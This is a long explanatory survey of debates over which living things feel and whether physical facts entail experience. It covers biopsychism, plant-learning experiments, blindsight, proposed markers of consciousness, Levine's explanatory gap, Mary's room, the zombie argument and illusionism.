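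Reber and colleagues also raise the "emergentist's dilemma". Anyone who claims that birds were the first creatures to feel must explain how they evolved from ancestors that were "dumb as rocks". Reber and colleagues admit that they face a version of this problem, since they must explain how feeling arose along with the first cells. Their theory places the transition at the origin of life but doesn't explain it. They also argue that traits as different as photosynthesis and flight had precursors in ancient microbes. But a precursor can exist without the trait it leads to, so ancient microbes may have had precursors of feeling without feeling anything.

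Even if every organism on Earth is sentient, life may not entail sentience. Reber and colleagues are looking for the parts of a cell that create feeling, and their candidates include its membrane and internal skeleton. If these parts produce feeling only because of the actual psychophysical laws, identical cells could feel nothing under different laws.

Biopsychists also have to say what happens to sentience when cells join together. Reber's group thinks that each of the trillions of cells in a human body keeps its own sentience while contributing to the person's. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's remark that someone who hears the roar of the sea hears every wave, but not distinctly enough to notice any one of them. Robinson and colleagues cite the objection that the nervous system could not do so much unconsciously if every nerve cell were conscious. This objection is weak because a nerve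 cell could feel something that the person did not.

Brain injuries are a more serious difficulty. Some patients permanently lose consciousness while their bodies go on digesting food and healing wounds. A biopsychist could say that the cells of such a patient still feel, but the patient as a whole would still be a living organism that was not sentient, which biopsychists say cannot happen. A biopsychist could instead suppose that the patient still has feelings that nobody can detect.

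### Whether only animals feel

None of this shows that only animals are sentient, a view called zoopsychism. Thompson tentatively defended this view in his book *Mind in Life* (2007) but now finds his reasons unconvincing. One reason was that a creature could feel something only if it could form intentions about it. He now thinks he confused having a feeling with being able to recognise it as one's own.

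Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of consciousness, point out that people and other animals can evaluate things and coordinate their movements unconsciously. They see no reason why bacteria should need feelings to do the same. Thompson replies that someone who unconsciously keeps her balance while walking is still a conscious being, and may be able to do it only because she is. A bacterium is a very different organism, he argues, so we cannot infer from the human case that its swimming is unconscious. He is right about that, but the human cases do show that we cannot infer feeling from this kind of behaviour either.

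Other zoopsychists explain sentience by nerve cells. One proposal is that it comes from the sudden electrical changes when a nerve cell fires. Thompson answers that many kinds of cells signal electrically, including amoebae, bacteria and plant cells. Large networks of nerve cells do produce electrical fields across the whole brain, and these change when a person falls asleep or wakes up. It is still unclear whether all feeling requires such fields or only the kind that people have.

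Ginsburg and Jablonka propose a sophisticated form of learning as a sign of consciousness. Thompson points out that even if only conscious animals can learn in this way, organisms that can't might still feel things.

He also thinks both sides are arguing in a circle, because researchers need a tested theory of consciousness to find out which organisms feel, but need to know which organisms feel to test the theory. Ginsburg and Jablonka start with abilities that accompany consciousness in people, whereas Reber's group starts with single cells. Thompson would accept the assumption that all life feels if it led to enough new models and experiments. These would have to improve our understanding of feeling itself, since experiments on how cells sense things would be useful whether or not the cells were sentient.

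Robinson and colleagues point out that damage to certain parts of the brain can take away consciousness, and that electrical stimulation can produce sensations. These findings are strong evidence that human experience depends on the brain. They also give some support to the view that nervous systems are necessary for feeling, but they cannot rule out that feeling has a different basis in bacteria.

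### Continuity between life and mind

Someone can reject biopsychism and still think minds developed out of living processes. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson defended "deep continuity", the view that minds are organised on the same principles as living things, but in a richer form. Wheeler (2011), in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, objects that this does not explain how minds began. Thompson says all living things make sense of their surroundings, and that sense-making is cognition. On this view, bacteria already have minds of a sort, and human minds are only a more elaborate form of them. Wheeler thinks the result resembles panpsychism and hides the problem of where minds came from.

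Whether Wheeler's objection succeeds depends on what "cognition" means. If it means only sense-making, Thompson explains how it began, through self-production and adaptivity. The origin of feeling then remains a separate problem, as he acknowledges in the later paper. If "cognition" means something that a bacterium does not obviously have, the objection is a good one.

Wheeler prefers a kind of continuity in which mindless processes and minds share a pattern. He suggests that genes and brain states both work as codes that produce results only with help from their surroundings. For example, the sex of a Mississippi alligator depends on how warm its nest was, not on its genes alone. Similarly, a driver can get to San Jose by following road signs, without having the whole route in her head. Accepting this does not require thinking that genes have minds. In Wheeler's words, "life is in mind,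 but mind is not in life". But his sketch is about how brains guide behaviour and does not explain why any of it feels like something.

Godfrey-Smith tries to make the origin of feeling less mysterious by looking at metabolism. Leibniz argued that if we could walk around inside a thinking machine as we would a mill, we would see only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that the inside of a cell is nothing like a mill. Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and cells work by nudging this random motion in useful directions. We may find it hard to believe that matter could feel partly because we are imagining the wrong kind of matter. This is a reason to distrust the intuition, but it does not explain how a cell or a brain could feel.

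Godfrey-Smith thinks metabolism produces a subject in a minimal sense. A bacterium controls its own boundary and seeks some conditions while avoiding others, so it has a point of view in a richer sense than a digital camera does. He also sees how this could lead to biopsychism. If experience is just what cognition feels like from the inside, then bacteria, which have a very simple form of cognition, may have a very simple form of experience.

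Godfrey-Smith takes this argument seriously but prefers the view that feeling requires richer forms of sensing and acting. Nervous systems probably evolved around 700 million years ago and may at first have done little more than coordinate the body. From about 540 million years ago, animals had good eyes, legs and claws, and many hunted others. He suggests that at least from then on, differences in experience between animals were mostly a matter of degree.

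If feeling developed gradually, it need not have appeared at some moment as something wholly new, as Swinburne believes it did. Nor would the first clearly sentient animals have had parents that felt nothing at all. But it is hard to understand how a creature could be partway between feeling nothing and feeling something, and Godfrey-Smith admits that the difference between no experience and very little is hard to think about.

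He also has trouble explaining why the gradual development did not begin with bacteria. In his later book *Metazoa* (2020), he says that when one looks at what bacteria do, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson replies that their behaviour looked different to him after Lynn Margulis showed him her films of microbes. Neither impression is strong evidence, since both men were watching the same sort of behaviour.

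### What "complex life" means

Gough (2026), in *Life, but Not as We Know It*, distinguishes structural complexity, which means having many different parts in an elaborate arrangement, from dynamic complexity, which means behaving in complicated ways. His example of dynamic complexity without structural complexity is a flock of starlings. Each bird follows simple rules, but together they produce very complicated movements.

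According to Gough, the leading definitions of life are about dynamic complexity, so that a system is alive if it actively maintains itself in sufficiently complex ways, whatever its size, speed or ingredients. He takes this idea from the free energy principle, but many people who reject that principle's mathematics also accept the idea. The definition is still somewhat vague. Critics say the mathematics cannot distinguish things that actively maintain themselves from things that are merely stable. If the mathematics were the test of life, biopsychists might have to attribute feelings to some very unlikely objects.

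An oak or a beetle is structurally complex because it has specialised parts. Bacteria are much less structurally complex, but they are still complex in the dynamic sense. Godfrey-Smith notes that even the simplest known cells use many hundreds of chemicals, and that biologists know of no simple metabolisms.

The claim that complex life entails consciousness is ambiguous. If "complex" refers to the self-maintenance that all organisms carry out, the claim is a version of biopsychism. If it refers to specialised parts, the claim covers oaks and beetles but not bacteria. The enactive argument does not automatically extend to oaks and beetles, because Thompson's *Reply to Commentaries* (2011) leaves open whether a multicellular organism is itself autopoietic or merely depends on cells that are.

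Gough uses the definition to criticise fine-tuning arguments. Physicists often say that if the constants of nature had been different, matter would have collapsed into a dense lump or scattered too thinly to form molecules, and nothing could have lived. Gough replies that such conditions would rule out only life as we know it. For all anyone knows, a dense universe could contain tiny, fast self-maintaining systems, and a sparse one could contain huge, slow ones.

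Gough thinks familiar physics is a poor guide to such unfamiliar conditions. A lump of gold is yellow and chemically inert, but clusters of a few hundred gold atoms can turn a liquid red and speed up chemical reactions. He says scientists could not have predicted this from their models.

Gough claims that nobody knows whether life is common in other possible universes. This seems too strong for the most extreme universes. A system cannot maintain itself unless its parts affect one another repeatedly, so a universe whose particles flew apart and never met again would contain no life of any size. Gough's doubts are reasonable for less extreme universes, and they make it very hard to estimate how probable complex life is.

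They count less against Swinburne's version of the argument, which is about human bodies, because those need carbon and water even if life in general does not. Gough also considers the reply that fine-tuning arguments are about observers who can think. He answers that thinking, like life, may depend on what a system does, and that even if it requires some structure, it may not require much. But his definitions of life and thought do not mention experience, so a self-maintaining system in another universe might solve problems and still feel nothing.

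## Which biological complexity goes with experience

Oaks and beetles are both structurally complex, but most people who reject biopsychism would sooner attribute feelings to the beetle than to the oak. Perhaps only a particular kind of complexity brings experience. To find out which kind, researchers study the abilities and brain structures that accompany experience in people, then look for them in other organisms. Many start with learning, because people learn much from what feels good or bad.

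### Learning in plants

The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaves within seconds when knocked. Folding probably deters animals from eating the leaves, but it can cut photosynthesis by up to 40 per cent. Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower in environments*, tested whether the plants would stop folding in response to a harmless disturbance. They dropped 56 potted plants 15 centimetres onto foam, in seven rounds of 60 drops over one day. Leaves began to reopen after four to six drops, and by the end they had stopped closing altogether. The change was faster in dim light, where losing photosynthesis harms a plant most.

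The plants might have run out of energy. To check, the researchers shook them for five seconds, and the leaves folded again. Ten minutes later the leaves stayed open through another round of drops. This rules out exhaustion. But the botanist Lincoln Taiz objects in UC Santa Cruz's *Plants don't think, they grow* that the shaking was much more violent than the drops. The plants' cells might have become less sensitive, as people stop noticing a smell, and a stronger jolt could still have made the leaves fold. A new disturbance no stronger than a drop would have been a better test.

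The evidence for lasting memory is also weaker than it first appears. After six days, plants in dim light responded as they had at the end of training. But the researchers measured the leaves only after all 60 drops, by which time even an untrained plant's leaves would have started to reopen. Gagliano and colleagues acknowledge that the plants may have adjusted afresh during the test, though the team also saw some plants that never fully closed their leaves. They report that the effect lasted 28 days in plants moved from dim to bright light, but those plants' response in the first round after the break did not differ significantly from their response in either the last round of training or the first.

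Learning by association is more demanding. Pavlov's dogs, for example, came to salivate at a sound that regularly preceded food. In *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues tested pea seedlings for this kind of learning, growing each one in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew down one arm of the pipe, and an hour later a blue light came on. Some seedlings always got the light in the same arm as the fan, and others in the opposite arm. The researchers kept changing which arm got the light, so only the fan showed where it would appear.

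On the fourth day, 19 seedlings got neither fan nor light, and all of them grew towards where the light had last shone. Another 26 got only the fan, placed so that it predicted light in the other arm, and 17 of them grew into that arm. The difference between the groups is large, but the fan might merely have disrupted the seedlings' growth towards the last light. If it had made them grow at random, 17 or more of the 26 would still have grown into the predicted arm about 8 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, most seedlings again grew towards the fan, but only when they were trained during their normal daytime.

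Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more seedlings and an observer who did not know which treatment each had received. Among the 203 seedlings in the main comparisons, those tested with the fan did not differ significantly from those left alone (p = 0.34 when the fan and light had been in the same arm, 0.39 when they had been in different arms). But the seedlings left alone grew towards where the light had last been only slightly more often than chance.

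That gave the original team a good reply, because a dog that doesn't reliably salivate at food can't be used to test whether dogs learn to salivate at a bell. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues suggest in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020) that Markel put the mazes too close together, so that stray light reached the seedlings. Markel answers in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020) that nearly all the light came from inside each seedling's own maze. Markel finds it more surprising that the original seedlings always followed a single hour of light, since seedlings of another species barely begin to bend in that time.

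Markel's result therefore casts doubt on the original finding but does not show that peas cannot learn. MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* lists 11 problems that its researchers had when they tried to repeat the experiment. According to the University of Murcia, one difficulty with both studies is that nobody could watch the seedlings grow inside the opaque mazes.

Newer experiments have not settled whether plants learn. Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, repeatedly gave plants two days with light followed by one without. The plants began to move more in the early hours of days when light was due, and kept this pattern when the researchers shortened each day to 20 hours. Vishton and Bartosh call for a replication with more controls. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports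 that after a single training session combining ultrasound with drought, one stimulus could produce the gene activity normally produced by the other.

Even a successful replication might reveal little about feeling. In *Debunking a myth*, Jon Mallatt and his co-authors point out that a rat's spinal cord can learn by association after surgeons have cut it off from the brain. It can also learn to keep a leg raised for longer to avoid a shock. Since most researchers think an isolated spinal cord feels nothing, this kind of learning is poor evidence of consciousness. The argument is convincing if those researchers are right, but that is hard to confirm because a severed spinal cord couldn't report a feeling if it had one.

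Mallatt and his co-authors also compare how fast plants and animals signal injury. A wound signal in a plant travels about a millimetre a second, taking over a minute and a half to cover ten centimetres. The slow nerve signals that lead to human pain cover the same distance in a fifth of a second or less. Slowness alone hardly rules out feeling, because a plant's feelings might also be slow. A better objection to plant feeling is that brains rely on signals passing back and forth between regions, and nobody has detected electrical signalling of this kind in plants.

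Gagliano replies in Mongabay's *Are plants conscious* (2019) that criteria for consciousness in animals may not apply to plants. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2021), in *Consciousness and Cognition in Plants*, similarly say we should not rule out plant experience in advance. This is reasonable, but anyone who sets aside the animal criteria needs other evidence that plants feel.

### Complex processing without reported experience

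Some of the activity in a human brain seems to add little or nothing to experience. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that the average adult male brain has about 86 billion neurons, with about 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. In 2015, Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who had no cerebellum. She had learned to walk only at seven, and she had an unsteady gait and slightly slurred speech, but she was conscious, and she was married with a daughter.

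The number of neurons therefore cannot be all that matters. Their arrangement may matter more, because the cerebellum consists largely of similar circuits working side by side, whereas the cerebral cortex is full of two-way connections. The woman's brain could have compensated as it grew, but adults who lose much of the cerebellum to surgery or a stroke also remain conscious. These cases show that a person can have experiences without a cerebellum, but they don't rule out that a healthy cerebellum has feelings of its own, because the person would be unable to report them.

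In blindsight, people respond to things they say they cannot see. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who was blind in part of his visual field after surgery on his visual cortex. When they asked him to guess, he could point to flashes of light in the blind area and tell an X from an O. Another patient, T.N., lost his visual cortex on both sides of the brain after two strokes. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he could walk along a corridor without a stick and avoid boxes and other obstacles.

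Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that such patients have weak conscious vision but are reluctant to call it seeing. Suppose a patient's visual signal averages 0 without a flash and 1 with a flash, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If he says "yes" only when the signal is above 3, he will report about 2 per cent of the flashes. But if he has to say which of two moments contained a flash, he can pick the one with the stronger signal and be right 76 per cent of the time. The same faint experience could therefore explain both his good guesses and his denials.

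There is some evidence that apparent blindsight may be faint conscious vision. In 2008 Morten Overgaard and colleagues studied a patient who seemed to have blindsight when she could only say whether or not she saw an object. When they let her rate how clearly she saw each object on a four-point scale, her answers were more accurate when her ratings were higher. However, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey reported in 1997 that a patient called G.Y. detected still patterns better in two-choice trials than in yes-or-no trials, even after they allowed for any reluctance to say "yes". People with normal sight showed no such difference. G.Y. may have seen nothing, or his standard for saying "yes" may have varied from one trial to the next, which would also have lowered his yes-or-no score.

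Even if Phillips is right that blindsight is not seeing without experience, it shows that someone can use vision to get around obstacles when his visual experience is at best very faint.

### Three proposals

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Ginsburg and Jablonka take "unlimited associative learning" as a sign of consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features and new sequences of actions, build on earlier lessons and revise them when circumstances change. For example, a bee might learn that striped flowers with a lemon scent contain nectar, although flowers with only the stripes or only the scent do not.

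Ginsburg and Jablonka begin with features that many researchers associate with consciousness, such as attention, combining sensations into one object, evaluating things and distinguishing oneself from the world. They argue that an animal needs all of these working together for open-ended learning, which they find in most vertebrates, some arthropods and some molluscs, including octopuses. In their view, a person who lost this ability through brain damage could still be conscious, because consciousness does not consist of such learning. Their argument depends on the assumption that a creature with all the listed features also feels something.

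*Debunking a myth* sets out two criteria that Mallatt and Todd Feinberg use. To show emotional feelings, an animal must learn a completely new behaviour involving its whole body, as a rat does when it learns to walk to a lever and press it for food. This criterion is meant to exclude the spinal cord, which can only adjust a single response. To show experience of its surroundings, an animal must have a nervous system that maps its body and environment using several senses.

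Hunting spiders seem to use something like a map. In one experiment, a spider on top of a cylinder could see its prey on one of two perches. To reach it, the spider had to climb down, lose sight of the prey and choose between two winding routes. The prey was sealed in plastic, so the spiders had no scent to follow, yet they usually took the correct route two to four times as often as the wrong one. Mallatt and his co-authors contrast this with a roundworm they consider unconscious, which follows smells and tastes to its food.

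Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid) meet both criteria. Beetles are arthropods, so they count as conscious, contrary to Swinburne's view. Mallatt and his co-authors find it reassuring that two lines of reasoning lead to the same animals. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because an animal probably needs good maps to learn new whole-body behaviour, whether or not it feels anything.

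Blindsight also raises a problem for the mapping criterion. Feinberg and Mallatt think fish see consciously with a part of the midbrain called the optic tectum. People have the same structure, and it still maps the visual scene in patients who have lost their visual cortex, yet these patients report seeing little or nothing. Feinberg and Mallatt can reply that conscious vision moved to the cortex as mammals evolved. If so, a map that produces experience in one animal may not produce it in another.

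Taiz uses these criteria to argue that if some animals with nervous systems are unconscious, then plants, which have no neurons, must be unconscious too. In *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness*, Taiz, Alkon and colleagues complain that believers in plant consciousness overlook how complex brains are. But something that fails the criteria might still be able to feel, as Thompson says of Ginsburg and Jablonka's test.

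Walter Veit's proposal concerns what he calls "pathological complexity", the difficulty of the trade-offs an organism faces over its life as it tries to survive and reproduce. In principle, biologists could measure it by counting the variables and constraints in a mathematical model of the organism's best strategy.

In *Comparative Consciousness Research in Ecological Context*, Veit illustrates his view with Carolyn Ristau's studies of the piping plover, a small shorebird that nests on beaches. A parent has to balance feeding, guarding its eggs and fighting off neighbours. If a predator approaches, the parent can stay still or lead it away by pretending to have a broken wing, which uses more energy. Ristau found that when a person didn't follow a displaying plover, the bird often stopped and came closer, or made its display more intense.

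Veit thinks feelings help animals choose between competing needs by making those needs comparable. A plover that is both hungry and frightened can compare how bad the two feelings are. He thinks such feelings first evolved in the Cambrian period, when animals developed bodies that could do many more things.

But all organisms face some pathological complexity. An oak has to divide its resources between growth, defence and acorns for centuries. Veit does not think plants are conscious, and he particularly emphasises how many different actions an organism can take. He also accepts that unconscious mechanisms can deal with complexity. A computer program could rank a plover's options by a numerical score, so Veit still has to explain why the plover's scores should feel good or bad.

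### Veit and de Weerd on evolutionary evidence

The philosopher Christian de Weerd (2025) doubts that evolutionary reasoning alone can answer this kind of question. He prefers to start with experiments that compare conscious and unconscious processing in people, who can report what they experience. Researchers can then look for signs of conscious processing in animals. Fossils show that Cambrian animals had new bodies and ways of life, but de Weerd thinks they cannot show which of the animals' mental processes were conscious unless we assume an answer or take one from human experiments.

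In *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit (2025) replies that he never proposed to ignore the human evidence. Biologists use what they know about human eyes when they study how eyes evolved, and nobody thinks this makes their explanations less evolutionary. He also warns that a theory based mainly on people may mistake peculiarities of human experience for features of all experience. De Weerd grants that human evidence becomes less reliable for more distantly related animals.

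Veit is right that he can use both kinds of evidence, and evolutionary history can count against some theories. A theory on which experience requires language, for example, would have trouble explaining pain in dogs. But the comparison with eyes does not answer de Weerd's main objection. A palaeontologist can recognise a fossil eye by its lenses, but no part of a fossil is recognisable as a feeling. To conclude that Cambrian animals felt hunger, rather than merely having a mechanism that made them eat, Veit must establish a link between behaviour and feeling from living creatures, and ultimately from people.

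### How researchers calibrate a marker

A laboratory checks a pregnancy test by trying it on women it already knows are pregnant and women it knows are not. Researchers cannot check a marker of animal consciousness this way because they would already have to know which animals feel, which is the circle Thompson describes. But they can compare what people do consciously with what people do unconsciously.

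In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone followed by a puff of air to the eye. When the tone was still sounding as the puff arrived, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they noticed the connection. When a gap of half a second or a second separated the two, only those who noticed the connection learned. Learning across a gap therefore looked like a sign of consciousness. But in 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues found this kind of learning in some patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. The experiment alone could not show whether those patients were conscious after all or the sign was unreliable.

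This uncertainty is greater for other species. A honeybee might learn across a gap because it is aware of the connection, or it might do unconsciously what people can do only consciously. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by checking whether several markers that appear together in people also appear together in bees. If they do, it is more likely that bees feel, but researchers would still be relying on markers established in creatures they already took to be conscious.

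Even a perfectly reliable marker of experience would show only that certain abilities and experience go together on Earth. The connection might be a psychophysical law that could have been different. A functionalist would say instead that an animal with the right organisation necessarily feels pain, but support for that claim would come from an argument about what pain is, not from more experiments on bees.

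## Whether physical facts entail experience

Suppose neuroscientists discover exactly which process in the cook's brain accompanies the pain of her burn. They could still ask whether that process guarantees the pain. If it does, they could ask whether reasoning alone could show this or whether only a law of nature connects the two. Few philosophers now think a similar question remains about life once biologists have explained what living things do. Whether experience is different is one of the main disputes in the philosophy of mind.

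### Life and the vitalists

Vitalists thought that living things needed something beyond ordinary physics and chemistry to grow, repair themselves and reproduce. Biologists gradually found mechanisms for all three. For example, a cell copies its DNA by separating the two strands and building a matching strand along each. Someone who understands this, and how the cell then divides, doesn't need a further explanation of why it amounts to reproduction. The same is true of growth and metabolism, and once biologists have explained all these processes, they have no separate thing called life left to explain.

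Chalmers thinks explaining experience is different from explaining what the body does. When a cook burns her hand, neuroscientists could explain how her skin sends signals to her brain, how her attention turns to her hand, how her arm moves and why she says "that hurts". Chalmers argues that physical accounts explain only how things are arranged and what they do, and that someone could understand all of this and still wonder why the burn hurts.

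In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher Dennett imagines a vitalist who argues about life the way Chalmers argues about consciousness. This vitalist admits that biologists will explain reproduction, growth and self-repair, but calls these the easy problems. He claims he can imagine something that does all these things but isn't alive. Dennett thinks the vitalist is wrong about what he can imagine, and asks how Chalmers knows that he isn't making the same mistake.

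Chalmers replies that real vitalists didn't argue like this. They doubted that physical mechanisms could do what organisms do, and their doubts disappeared when biologists found the mechanisms. The vitalist philosopher C. D. Broad, for instance, held in 1925 that being alive just means behaving in certain ways, but denied that the same was true of consciousness. Garrett (2006) nevertheless argues in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness* that Dennett's comparison has merit.

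Dennett's vitalist is imaginary, so the history matters less than it might seem. The example shows that someone could feel sure that something had been left out and be wrong, but it does not show that Chalmers is wrong. The vitalist cannot point to anything a bacterium has besides its parts and activities, whereas the cook seems to be directly aware of her pain.

Dennett denies that the cook is aware of anything more than functions. The things he lists as impressive about his own consciousness include being distracted and being moved to tears by remembering a loved one's death. He thinks that if he took away everything these states do, he would have nothing left to wonder about. Similarly, if the cook's burn did not make her want to pull away, distract her or make her wish it would stop, it is hard to see why anyone would still call it pain.

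This is a good objection to the idea that pain is a pure sensation with no connection to what people want or do. But it shows at most that pain requires these functions, as a flame requires oxygen. Chalmers is asking whether the functions could exist without pain.

Dennett also mocks Chalmers's proposal that experience is a basic feature of the world, like mass or charge. He compares it to "cutism", the theory that cuteness is a basic feature of the world because some things just are cute. Physicists had independent evidence for mass and charge, and Dennett thinks Chalmers has none for experience. Chalmers would say that experience is one of the things that need explaining, not something he introduced to explain something else. They disagree about what the evidence is. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers calls this a "Great Divide" and admits that he cannot prove to people on the other side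 that there is anything more to explain.

### Levine's explanatory gap

*Materialism and Qualia* (Levine, 1983) compares the statements "heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibers". (C-fibers are nerve fibers that carry signals from injured tissue to the spinal cord, but philosophers use them to stand for whatever brain process goes with pain.) People knew heat as what makes mercury expand and some gases rise. Physicists can explain how moving molecules do this, which leaves nothing about heat to explain except the feeling of warmth.

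The statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres explains how an injury makes someone pull her hand away. But it doesn't explain why the firing feels like pain rather than a tickle, or why it feels like anything. Levine calls this the explanatory gap.

Other complex properties do not seem to leave a gap like this. Clark (2021), in *Consciousness, Emergence, and the Limits of Poetic Naturalism*, gives the example of a non-stick frying pan. No single molecule is non-stick, but the chemical bonds in the coating explain why food slides off. The physicist Sean Carroll thinks that talk about experiences is a useful, less detailed way of describing physical processes. Clark replies that nobody has given a similar explanation of how a brain produces pain, and that having two vocabularies for the brain does not provide one.

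Levine thinks it would be odd for the link between brain and pain to have no explanation, because physicalists expect the workings of complicated things to be intelligible from the workings of simpler ones. He accepts that some facts have no explanation, and does not expect anyone to explain why the gravitational constant has the value it does. But that constant belongs to a basic law about all matter, whereas experience seems to occur only in highly organised systems, where physicalists would not expect inexplicable facts to appear for the first time.

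The gap also makes it hard to know which physical state pain is. Levine imagines aliens who behave as people do when injured, but who have hydraulic nervous systems with "D-valves". If pain is the firing of C-fibres, the aliens feel none, but if it is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves, they can feel it too. Observations of people fit both hypotheses equally well. Researchers who study pain in bees have a similar problem.

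Levine did not conclude that physicalism is false, since people might be unable to understand how a brain process could be a pain even if it is one. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has since become more doubtful that physicalists can explain this, and has moved towards the view that experience is something new that physical facts do not account for.

### Mary and the colour red

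Frank Jackson drew the stronger conclusion. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, imagines a scientist called Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about the world, including everything about how brains respond to colour. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. She seems to learn something, namely what it is like to see red. Jackson argues as follows:

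1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. At that point some facts about them are still unknown to her, since she discovers something new about them when she gets out.
3. So there are truths about other people that are not physical.

The argument concerns other people's experiences. Mary had never seen red before her release, so there were no facts about her own experiences of red for her to miss, but other people had been seeing red all along. Jackson also denies that Mary could have worked out what seeing red is like by thinking harder in her room.

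David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow reply that Mary gains abilities rather than facts. She can now imagine and remember red, just as someone who learns to ride a bicycle can do something new without discovering a new fact about bicycles. Jackson answers that Mary might recall a lecture on scepticism about other minds and wonder whether tomatoes look to other people as they look to her. Her abilities stay the same while she wonders, so she must be wondering about a fact.

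Jackson's answer makes it plausible that there is a factual question here. But Mary already knows that other people's brains respond to tomatoes just as hers does. A physicalist can say she knew the answer all along but does not recognise it in its new form.

Paul Churchland objected that the argument would also refute dualism. If a dualist lectured Mary about non-physical "ectoplasm" over her black-and-white television, she would still learn something when she saw the tomato. Jackson replied that Mary could learn all of physics from black-and-white lectures, but that dualists have no reason to think she could learn everything about experience that way. Jackson's reply seems right, since dualists never claimed that lectures could convey what red looks like.

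Jackson later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he says that a perfect reasoner could, in principle, deduce what red is like from enough physical information. He compares this with motion. If moving is just being in different places at different times, as it seems to be in our world, anyone who knows where everything is at every moment can deduce what is moving. He now thinks experience consists in representing the world in a certain way, and that the physical facts settle what a brain represents.

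### The zombie argument

Chalmers's best-known argument does not depend on what anyone learns. Let P stand for all the physical facts about the universe, down to the position of every particle, and let Q stand for a fact about experience, such as the fact that the cook is in pain. If P held and Q did not, there would be an exact physical copy of the cook who dropped the pan, ran to the tap and said that her hand hurt, but who felt no pain. If she felt nothing at all, she would be a zombie. The argument has three premises:

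1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If P without Q is conceivable, then P without Q is metaphysically possible.
3. If P without Q is metaphysically possible, then physicalism is false.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

Premise 3 follows from the definition of physicalism, the view that the physical facts necessitate all the others. Premise 2, the step from conceivability to possibility, is the most contested.

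In premise 1, an idea is "conceivable" if no amount of reasoning would reveal a contradiction in it, which is a stricter test than being easy to picture. In 1644 the mathematician Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number, and this was not obviously absurd. But in 1903 Frank Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, so a prime 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not conceivable in this sense. Chalmers claims that zombies are conceivable in this sense.

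Some philosophers think it is too confident to deny that physical facts entail experience, because a future science might show why brains must feel. Chalmers replies that new theories in physics would still describe structures and how they change. Physicists might deduce other structures and changes from these, such as the shape of a cell or the path of an arm, but he thinks they could not deduce a feeling.

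Water seems to be a counterexample to premise 2, because it is conceivable that water is not H2O but, if Kripke is right, impossible. Chalmers answers that a possible world still fits the thought, one in which the seas are full of XYZ. Someone who thinks our world might turn out to be like this is thinking of something possible, and is wrong only to say that water itself could have been XYZ.

Chalmers then asks whether people could be misdescribing a possible world in a similar way when they think of zombies. They could hardly be wrong about the lack of pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain, whereas a liquid can look like water without being water. But they could be wrong to call the world physically identical to ours, since it might match ours in everything physicists can measure but differ in whatever underlies those measurements. Chalmers allows for this, so his full conclusion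 is that either physicalism is false or the hidden nature of matter accounts for experience. The second option is called Russellian monism.

Physicalists who reject both options, but accept that zombies are conceivable, must say that no possible world matches what is conceived. Chalmers says that there are no other examples of this kind of necessity, and that philosophers believe in it only to save physicalism.

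Keith Frankish objected in 2007 that premise 2 could equally be used to defend physicalism. He described "anti-zombies", such as a copy of the cook who is in pain in a world with the same physical facts as ours and nothing non-physical. If anti-zombies are conceivable, then by premise 2 they are possible, and physical facts alone can suffice for pain. If those facts suffice in one world, they suffice in every world where they hold, and zombies are impossible. Zombies and anti-zombies therefore cannot both be conceivable if premise 2 is true.

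Chalmers would have to say that anti-zombies only seem conceivable. He has a reason, since he thinks no physical description could entail a feeling. But many people find anti-zombies at least as easy to imagine as zombies, which makes it harder to treat the conceivability of zombies as obvious.

### Functionalism and illusionism

Some functionalists reject premise 1 because they think "pain" simply means a state with the right causes and effects. If so, P entails Q a priori, just as it entails that the cook is alive. Her supposed zombie copy would have such a state, and so would be in pain.

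Ned Block objected to functionalism by imagining that the population of China organised itself to carry out the functions of a mind in pain. It seems possible that the nation as a whole would feel nothing. A functionalist can answer that people are bad at judging such strange cases, and that a brain might seem just as unlikely to feel anything if someone could watch its individual cells at work. This weakens Block's objection, but it doesn't show that "pain" means only a state with certain causes and effects.

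Jackson's later view faces a similar objection. A fuel gauge represents how full a tank is, in the sense that it responds to the fuel. Physical facts explain that kind of representation, but Chalmers says that explaining it does not explain experience. If "representing" instead means having an experience of something, explaining it would explain experience, but nobody has shown that physical facts can explain representation in this sense.

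Illusionists deny that there is any experience of the kind that seems hard to explain physically. According to Frankish, who named the view, the brain misrepresents its own states as having private, indescribable qualities. Illusionists accept that people are in pain in the functional sense, and that pain matters. They think scientists need to explain why people are so sure that there is something more than this. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) says that researchers should ask what happens after the brain makes information conscious, and that answering this would dissolve the supposed further problem.

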